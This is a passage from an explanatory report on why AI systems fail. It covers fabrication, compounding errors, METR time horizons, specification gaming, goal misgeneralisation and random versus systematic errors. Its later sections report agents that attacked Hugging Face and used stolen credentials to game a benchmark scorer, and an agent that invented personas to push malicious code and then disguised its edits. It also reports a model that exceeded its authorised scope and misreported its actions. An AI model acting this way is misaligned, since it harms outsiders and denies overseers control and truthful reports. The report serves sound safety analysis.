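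Kalai and colleagues support their explanation with proofs and a survey of benchmarks. The proofs show that guessing improves a model's expected score under the usual grading, but not how much of today's fabrication results from that incentive. Developers set their own training rewards, so they could penalise false answers even if public benchmarks don't. An experiment that changed the grading and measured the effect on fabrication would be more convincing. The proposed grading scheme also treats a biography with one wrong date the same as an entirely invented one, and it works only if the model can estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

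Several studies have found that letting a model search the web also reduces fabrication. But Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing is still rewarded more than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing useful.

Fabrication rates depend on the questions. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, for example. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports how often ten small open models answered instead of abstaining, with rates from 12.7% for Qwen 9B, which has nine billion weights, to 43.3% for Gemma 4B. In four of the five model families the larger model had the lower rate, but Ministral 14B (38.0%) had a higher rate than Ministral 3B (25.2%). All ten are far smaller than the leading commercial systems, so these figures are a poor guide to how often GPT-6 Astra fabricates.

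### Uneven competence

A general system that can do a hard task often fails at a similar one that people find easier, sometimes because of the form in which it receives the task. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then among the best open models, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE and K) rather than as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one D.

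By 2026, general systems were failing at different easy tasks than before. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) tested agents on scientific data analysis, including tasks that required training models. Some agents improved their solution over several rounds and then submitted a version worse than one they already had. Keeping the best version is much simpler than producing it, though an agent has to be able to tell which one is best. Agents also stopped long training runs on weak or even fabricated evidence of a problem. Those built on GPT-5.4 often avoided installing software packages and sometimes rewrote standard functions from scratch instead.

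METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, and failed in every attempt on another third. METR normally makes six attempts per task. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. The time a person needs for a task therefore only roughly predicts how hard it is for an agent.

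### How errors build up over many steps

Even a system that rarely fails at any one step can fail at most long tasks. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the steps are independent and any error ruins the result, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 100-step task succeeds 36.6% of the time.

The same arithmetic shows how much small improvements can matter. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive that the longest task a system completes with probability *s* is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is the probability that it completes each step correctly.

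| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 36.6% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 90.5% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99.0% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising a system's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a benchmark of single questions, but it would let the system complete tasks ten times as long. Errors don't compound in a classifier that labels unrelated pictures, because a mistake on one picture doesn't affect the next. They do compound in a driverless car, which is also a narrow system, so compounding comes from acting in sequence rather than from breadth of purpose.

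### METR's time horizons

Real tasks are not divided into equal steps, so METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. It runs each agent on tasks with known or estimated human times, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% time horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons measure human working time, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

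METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) suggested that this is because an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute a task would take a human, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If so, the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

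Ord's model implies, without further data, that the 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in METR's first results, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise in the data.

Claude Opus 4.5 fitted a constant failure rate much worse. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With that 50% horizon, a constant failure rate would give an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

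Some of the gap may be noise. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes for the 50% horizon. If the true value were 110 minutes and the 80% horizon stayed at 27, the ratio between them would be 0.25. METR has since expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, which raised the estimate for Opus 4.5 to 320 minutes and narrowed the interval to 170–729 minutes. However, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

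### What the mismatch means

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord abandoned the assumption that AI agents fail at a constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, which gives the chance of completing a task of length *t* as e^(−(*t*/λ)^*k*), where λ sets the time scale. When *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when *k* is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. The fitted values of *k* clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, while the value for people was about 0.37. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task.

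A *k* of 0.6 lowers the predicted ratio between the horizons from 0.32 to 0.15, which is closer to the measured 0.09. Matching 0.09 would require a *k* of about 0.48. Ord expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low *k* and was puzzled that the fit gave it about the same value as other agents.

The Weibull curve matters most to users who need high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, a constant failure rate implies a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, but a *k* of 0.6 implies about 15 seconds. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer, so the length of task these agents can complete 99% of the time is still unknown.

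A low ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon does not prove that the failure rate falls during a task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes. The failure rate is constant within every task, but over the whole set the 80% horizon is 21 minutes and the 50% horizon is 112 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. The ratio is low because the agent's failures at short lengths are mostly on hard tasks, which leaves mainly the easy tasks to succeed on at longer lengths. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. GPT-5 always solves some tasks and never solves others, which suggests that such differences between tasks are large.

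Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's cannot separate the two explanations, however precise the measurements. Repeated attempts at the same task give some of the missing information. In Zhao's model, two attempts at a task are as likely to both succeed as one attempt at a task 2^(1/*k*) times as long, where *k* now describes a single task. If the failure rate is constant, *k* is 1, and an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two attempts at a one-hour task as in one attempt at a two-hour task. If the failure rate rises during a task, *k* is above 1 and the equivalent single task is shorter than two hours.

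This method gave no evidence that failure rates fall in METR's data. It suggested that the rates rise for the five strongest models in the original data, but in the newer data the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao's results rest on assumptions that the data cannot confirm, and the apparent rise may only mean that longer tasks are disproportionately difficult. The work is also a preprint by one author, who relied on AI assistants for much of the mathematics, so others need to check it.

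### Watching the same task get longer

A more direct approach is to lengthen one task and measure how the error rate changes. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model did not need outside knowledge or have to make a plan, so any failure was in execution.

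Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, contrary to the assumption of a constant failure rate.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns that the model receives. When they corrected all the past answers, the largest models were still almost perfect at turn 100. When they inserted mistakes instead, accuracy at turn 100 fell with the number of mistakes. They call this effect self-conditioning, and larger models were just as susceptible to it. A model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a record full of errors with another error.

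Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. These models could also do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions each model could complete in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out its reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six, while Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one error per 10,000 additions.

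Keeping a running total is much simpler than real work, but Sinha and colleagues found self-conditioning in agents on more realistic benchmarks too, including one that simulates online shopping. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that failure rates accelerate over long tasks, though its figures are hard to reconcile. It gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and a projected success rate of 0.42 over eight steps, but eight independent steps at 0.61 would all succeed only 2% of the time.

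In real work, a system can also correct some of its mistakes, which the addition test does not count. A coding agent, for example, can run its program, read the error message and fix the fault. An agent with 99% success per step has a 36.6% chance of completing 100 steps. If it caught and fixed nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step would rise to 99.9%, and its chance of completing all 100 steps would rise to 90.5%.

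## When a system competently does the wrong thing

In a failure of aim, a system has the skill it needs but uses it to do something its makers or users did not intend. A model that loses count in a long addition instead lacks a skill, and newer models lose count less often. Failures of aim have two main causes. In specification gaming, the stated objective is wrong or incomplete, and the system scores well on it in a way its designers did not want. Researchers also call this reward hacking when the objective is a training reward. In goal misgeneralisation, the objective is right, but the system learns a different aim that earns the same reward during training. When conditions change, it keeps its skill but uses it to pursue that other aim.

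A system's score usually shows whether it has gamed its specification or learned the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that specification gaming earns a high reward, while goal misgeneralisation earns a low one. An investigator can therefore score the behaviour against the original objective. A high score points to a fault in the objective. If the score is low but the system still acts skilfully, it has probably learned a different goal.

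### The circuit that became a radio

Krakovna retells an experiment in which the researchers Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. A genetic algorithm generates many candidate designs, scores them, and alters and combines the best to make the next generation. This one, working on a configurable circuit board, arrived at a makeshift radio that output the right pattern by picking up signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own.

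The design succeeded by the stated objective. The score depended only on the output signal, not on its source. An engineer who orders an oscillator assumes the circuit will still work in another room, but the score didn't include that requirement. Bird and Layzell could have added it by scoring every design in several places, or inside a shielded box. But they would first have had to realize that a circuit could pass the test by picking up radio signals, and people usually discover such gaps only after a system has used one.

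### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents earned a reward of 10 only for collecting the coin, so the reward matched what the researchers wanted. The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

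"Get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward on every level with the coin at the right-hand end, so the training could not favour one goal over the other. The network that told stars from moons by their position failed because of the same ambiguity. It is hard to tell whether such an error in an image classifier comes from a lack of skill or the wrong goal, but the difference is clear in CoinRun, because the agent travels competently to the wrong place.

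The agents might also have learned to head for the wall, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases. The training method also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is coming. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, so two parts of the same trained system had learned different substitutes for the coin.

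A success rate alone can hide this kind of failure. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent that runs to the end of a level often hits the coin by accident, so the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

To make "acts skilfully towards the wrong aim" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a system's behaviour τ, the record of everything it did:

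*p*_agent(τ) = Σ_*R* *p*(τ | *R*) · η(*R*)

*p*_device(τ) = Σ_*d* *p*(τ | *d*) · η(*d*)

The first sum runs over every reward *R* that an agent might be pursuing, and the second over every fixed rule *d* with no goal. The weights η are how plausible each *R* or *d* was beforehand. A goal has misgeneralised if the system earns little reward in the new environment and, on average, *p*_agent is larger than *p*_device. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues applied this test to an agent that reliably walked to where its goal used to be. Pursuit of some goal explained the path about eight million times better than a fixed rule did. For an agent that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere, the probability that it was pursuing a goal was only about 7%. Nobody can do this calculation for a large language model, because there is no practical way to list and weigh all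 the goals it might have.

More varied training reduces misgeneralisation, which fell sharply in CoinRun when the coin was placed randomly in only 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result for an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, which then found coins anywhere. Variety helped less in mazes, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner and gradually enlarged the region where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The variety also has to be of the right kind, since the CoinRun levels already differed in every respect except the position of the coin.

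An agent can also learn to treat a means as a goal in itself. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. They trained it on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

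### Why narrow systems fail this way too

The genetic algorithm designed one circuit and the CoinRun agent played one game, so even very narrow systems can competently do the wrong thing. This failure requires optimisation, meaning a process that keeps whatever scores well, and a difference between what scores well and what the developers intended. General systems also fail this way, because developers train them by the same kind of process.

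Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. The training must be varied enough to produce skills that carry over to new situations, and there must be a substitute aim that correlates with the intended one in training but not later. They consider both conditions easy to meet, since almost every real problem requires varied training and has many possible substitutes. An agent without skills that carry over just gets stuck when its surroundings change. This failure therefore requires some competence, which helps explain why extra capability does not cure it.

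### What generality adds

A CoinRun agent can only run and jump, and the evolved circuit could use only the parts on its board and whatever signals reached it. A general agent can write programs, use online accounts and send messages to strangers, so it has many more unforeseen ways to raise a score.

A general system can also act on more things. A game-playing agent can't change the rule that awards the coin, however it jumps. A coding agent that has to pass a test can do so by repairing the program, but it may also be able to pass by editing the test, altering the record of its work or misleading the person who checks it.

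The effects of a failure can also spread beyond the task. Anyone can restart a game after a system misses a coin, but no one can unsend a message to a stranger. As with the driverless car, how far the effects spread depends more on a system's tools and surroundings than on how broad its purpose is.

General systems often have information about what people want, which the evolved circuit lacked. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes models that cheated in its tests even though their written reasoning showed awareness that this went against users' intentions. Clearer instructions work well when a system has too little information about what people want, but they should help less when it already has that information and acts against it.

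In 2015, Krakovna expected a general AI to have far worse unintended consequences than a narrow one, because the general AI would be more opaque and more powerful. A system with more ways to act, more targets and wider effects can do more harm in the worst case, but these factors don't determine how often it fails.

### A dispute about easily measured goals

Safety researchers disagree about whether a narrow system that optimises an easily measured goal fails differently from an agent with a wrong goal. Those who see a difference argue that a system that does harm by deliberately planning to get round people's objections is an agent with a wrong goal. If a narrower system does harm, they argue, people can keep working on the problem and replace the system. They also doubt that a system with a detailed understanding of the world would stay fixed on what is easy to measure, since a person who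 starts a new job with a few spoken instructions soon learns to pursue goals that nobody can measure.

Their opponents think the distinction matters little. Developers choose a system by trial and error, keeping whatever does well on a measure, so the system's understanding of the world does not determine which goal it ends up with. It may pursue the measure, or something unrelated that happened to accompany it in training, and people could lose control of events either way. These opponents consider it a wide-open empirical question whether goals learned on short, measurable tasks will turn into good ones on long tasks.

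The two sides also disagreed about a social network's news feed. One side cited it as software that pushes society towards polarisation without being an agent. The other compared it to a toaster, which pushes the world towards more toast, and argued that improving a news feed does not automatically make it better at polarising people. By contrast, they said, a process that tested countless variants against some long-term result would steer towards that result.

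Whether the measure was wrong or the system learned something else matters to an engineer looking for the cause of a failure, because the repairs are different. But a planning agent can also pursue a measurable goal. In July 2026, hundreds of agents planned for days to get a passing score on a benchmark.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a benchmark of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one named weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, intending them to work in isolation. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the records, and their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

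About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to private data there. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype not intended for release. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public.

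The trouble began with tasks that were accidentally impossible to solve as intended. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the benchmark's target programs cannot be broken into through the named weakness. Agents given these tasks looked for another way to get a passing score. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they held back from using this method because they had read the paper and expected the scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag.

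According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents were trying to defeat, so they could have passed by handing in the flags.

METR had AI agents classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned the scorer, 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining credentials or shared infrastructure. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully. It also found that agents often had no clear account of how the attack would help them and hoped to find something useful. The agent that collected more keys than it could use behaved similarly, though nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

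Much of this looks like specification gaming, since the agents were trying to get a pass they had not earned. But several ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task because the results might help other agents. An agent concerned only with its own score would not do that. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. A habit that was useful in training may therefore have carried over to a setting where nobody wanted it, which would be goal misgeneralisation. METR did not test this idea, because the scope it had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

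The agents had enough information to tell that the attack was not allowed, since their instructions restricted them to the named weakness. METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for any agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task, and found none. One agent wrote that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but continued to use stolen credentials. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined the attack.

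OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and agreed on its seven questions with the investigators. It could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR states that this left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although copies of it had taken part in the attack. They found that it often judged the agents' conduct too charitably.

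### Unsanctioned actions in British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

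In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of its attempt to solve the exercise. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", as in the stories where a wish comes true in a way the wisher never wanted.

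AISI counted such actions in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would do the same again, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that two independent testing organisations announced such cases on the same day.

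### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026, but shelved the model in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the reasons. The model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation", and in some tests it went beyond the task it had permission to do without checking back. It also fell short in how it reported its work to users, and did not always disclose its actions accurately.

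The same model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex work. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it is difficult to get an agent to push through obstacles without exceeding its permitted scope. A missing permission is one kind of obstacle, so training that rewards persistence may also teach a model to get past it. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause, and the press reports give no figures for how often the model exceeded its scope.

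### Misaimed systems or badly configured tests

The tests themselves explain part of the behaviour. ExploitGym gave many agents a task they could not complete honestly. AISI found that in some of its runs, a mistake in the prompt had led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. AISI had also left internet access open, turned off the filters that normally block hacking, and given no specific instruction against deceiving people. Some commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argue that ExploitGym was a significant cause and that testers should retire it.

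But in some of AISI's runs, the agent acted against outsiders even though it had everything it needed to solve the exercise as intended. AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra, before its release, on fully simulated targets. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued an attack after testers had told it explicitly that anything not listed was out of bounds. In some cases it recognised in its written reasoning that an action was outside the limits but went ahead anyway, arguing that the action was harmless or that no rule expressly forbade it.

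GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2% of these simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set. A flaw in the test cannot by itself explain why the models behaved differently, but some of the difference may come from skill. GPT-5.5 may have completed no attacks because it kept to the rules or because it was unable to carry one out, and a count of completed attacks does not distinguish the two. A model that attacked may also have treated the simulation as a game. AISI accepts that this could have influenced the results, but still counts the actions as failures to follow instructions.

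CoinRun suggests how a flawed test and a misaimed system can contribute to the same failure. As long as the coin was at the end of the level, an agent that went right looked the same as one that went for the coin. Moving the coin exposed a wrong aim the agent already had. An impossible task may do the same for a general agent. On tasks that have a solution, "do what the user asked" and "get a pass" mostly earn the same reward, but their rewards differ when an honest attempt cannot pass. The test's setup would then largely determine how often the failure appears, while training would determine what the agent does when it has the opportunity.

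This account fits the evidence better than bad tests alone do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions the reduced safeguards, but also describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for ordinary customers when the problems with that model appeared. However, nobody has published how often such problems occur in ordinary use, and AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

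METR wants companies to log such incidents and to let independent researchers study how the motives behind the worst ones arose in training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A useful experiment would be to give the same agents only solvable tasks, state the limits explicitly and count how many agents still overstep them. Outsiders cannot run this experiment on the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it and barred even its own researchers from using it.

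## Are errors random or systematic, and does that change with capability?

An error is random to the extent that it changes from one attempt to the next, and systematic to the extent that it stays the same. Kalai and colleagues saw random errors when they asked a model for the same birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. The CoinRun agents made a systematic error, running past the coin on level after level. Someone who has seen a systematic error can expect it to happen again, but can at most forecast how often a random error will happen.

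*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of language models' error is random. It suggests that when advanced systems fail on complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Errors can also be systematic in the sense that many models make the same ones, and they seem to become more so as models improve.

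### Bias and variance in a single model

Take a question with three options, A, B and C, where A is right. Write each answer as a list of three numbers, so that A is (1, 0, 0), B is (0, 1, 0) and C is (0, 0, 1). The squared error of an answer is the sum of the squared differences between its list and the right one, which is 0 for A and 2 for B or C. If a model answers the question many times, its average error splits into two parts:

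average error = ‖*y* − *f̄*‖² + average of ‖*f* − *f̄*‖²

Here *y* is the right answer, *f* is the answer on one attempt, *f̄* is the average answer over all attempts, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of squared differences. The squared bias, ‖*y* − *f̄*‖², measures how far the average answer is from the right one. The other term, the variance, measures how far single attempts are from the average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the average error, so it always lies between 0 and 1.

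| Ten attempts | Average answer | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten B | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Five A, five B | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Eight A, one B, one C | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.4 | 0.85 |

A model that moved from five right answers to eight would be more accurate, and the variance of its answers would fall from 0.5 to 0.34. But its error-incoherence would rise from 0.5 to 0.85, because its bias would fall even faster than its variance. If a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same, its error-incoherence on that question equals its share of right answers.

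For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. Suppose a model always gives the wrong answer, B, to one question and answers another as in the table's second row. Its error-incoherence is 0.5/3, or 0.17. If more training corrects the first answer and leaves the second question unaffected, the figure rises to 0.5, although the model is no more erratic.

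Statistics textbooks apply the same formula to a model trained repeatedly, on different data or from different random starting weights, to measure how much the resulting models disagree. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one model's weights fixed and vary its random choice of words. In some tests, they also vary the sample questions that come before the real one.

An image classifier normally makes the same mistake each time it is given the same picture, so all its errors count as bias, even if retrained copies would disagree about many pictures. A language model that always picked the most probable next word would also vary much less, but it wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. If a chatbot has more random errors than a classifier, the difference would therefore mostly reflect how the two produce their output, and only indirectly how general they are.

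### Longer reasoning goes with more random errors

Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in the summer of 2025 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice benchmarks on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), fixing bugs in real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On multiple-choice questions, the commercial models gave a probability for every option, so their answers could reflect uncertainty.

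The team sorted the questions by how much reasoning a model wrote before answering, or by how many actions it took when repairing software. In every setting, errors were more incoherent when the model reasoned longer or took more actions. On one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, though the team chose this example because it was among the most variable.

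Models usually reason for longer about harder questions, so the team also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median had clearly higher error-incoherence than the rest, although the two groups were about equally accurate. But when the team changed the models' settings to allow more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so extra reasoning alone does not seem to make errors more random.

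*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the pattern comes from the questions rather than the models. A short chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can justify more. If so, the pattern would still help with forecasting, since anyone can see how long an answer took, but it would be weak evidence about what happens inside a model.

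There is some evidence of how random variation builds up in agents. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same tasks and found that the same model could succeed on one run and fail on another because it drifted off the standard route to a solution. Each step off the route made the next step 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off it too, so a small random deviation early in a task can decide the result.

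Averaging several attempts reduces the random part of the error. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to the group size, and the bias did not change. On the question with five right answers and five Bs, averaging ten attempts would cut the variance from 0.5 to 0.05 and leave a squared bias of 0.5, so the remaining error would be almost entirely systematic. An agent often can't use this method, because it can't take an action ten times and keep the average.

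### Whether larger models make more random errors

The results for model size are less clear. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion weights on MMLU, grouping the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Accuracy rose with size in every group. Larger models also had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, a trend the team calls noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but error-incoherence did not rise with size on the hardest MMLU questions for Meta's Llama 3 models.

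The team also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million weights, to imitate an optimiser. The optimiser was a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function:

*f*(*x*) = ½(*x* − *b*)ᵀ*A*(*x* − *b*)

The lowest point of the bowl is *b*, and the matrix *A* makes the bowl curve 50 times as strongly in one direction as in another. Each trained model took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger models had much less bias, but their variance had shrunk less. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. The models always chose their most probable output, so the variance here comes from differences between starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same problem.

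In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* (2026), LessWrong user RobertM disputes the paper's emphasis on model size. RobertM points out that error-incoherence fell or stayed level as models grew in most of the experiments, and that for Gemma 3 it fell in four of the five groups of questions. The researchers replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two out of three settings show a clear rise in incoherence.

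Neither of those two settings, the bowl experiment and an earlier survey, tested a general AI system. In the survey, some people ranked 60 AI models, animals, humans and institutions by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single set of goals explained their behaviour. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. The survey had 15 participants and gives some idea of what people believe about intelligence, but it didn't measure variation between attempts.

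A technical reply, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), finds a problem in the main measure itself. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mostly used a version of the formula based on the −ln *p* loss instead of squared error. It averages the attempts by multiplying probabilities, so an option that gets zero on some attempts almost disappears from the average. When a model picks one option each time, nearly all the weight goes to its most common answer. The two parts of the error are then roughly:

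squared bias ≈ (*p*ₘ − *p*_right) × *L*

variance ≈ (1 − *p*ₘ) × *L*

Here *p*ₘ is the share of attempts that gave the most common answer, *p*_right is the share that gave the right one, and *L* is a constant. If the right answer is A and a model answers B six times and A four times, its error-incoherence is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If it answers A six times and B four times, the bias disappears and error-incoherence rises to about 1. It stays there as the model becomes more accurate, as long as it still makes some errors. With squared error, the same change would raise error-incoherence only from 0.4 to 0.6.

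A larger model is right more often, so error-incoherence can rise with size even if the model's behaviour becomes steadier. The technical reply recalculated the results with four other measures. All four were lower in the largest model than in the smallest in every family, whereas error-incoherence as originally defined was higher in the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models. The problem applies less to the commercial models, which gave probabilities. Hägele and colleagues also found the link with reasoning length when they used squared error, so that result is better supported.

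Hägele and colleagues forecast that errors in practice will become more random, mainly because more capable systems will take on longer tasks, even if model size alone has no such effect. In Qwen3, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length in nearly the same way at every model size, which supports this. However, all the language models they tested are more than a year older than GPT-6 Astra, and a task that required long reasoning in 2025 may now require very little.

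### From random errors to industrial accidents

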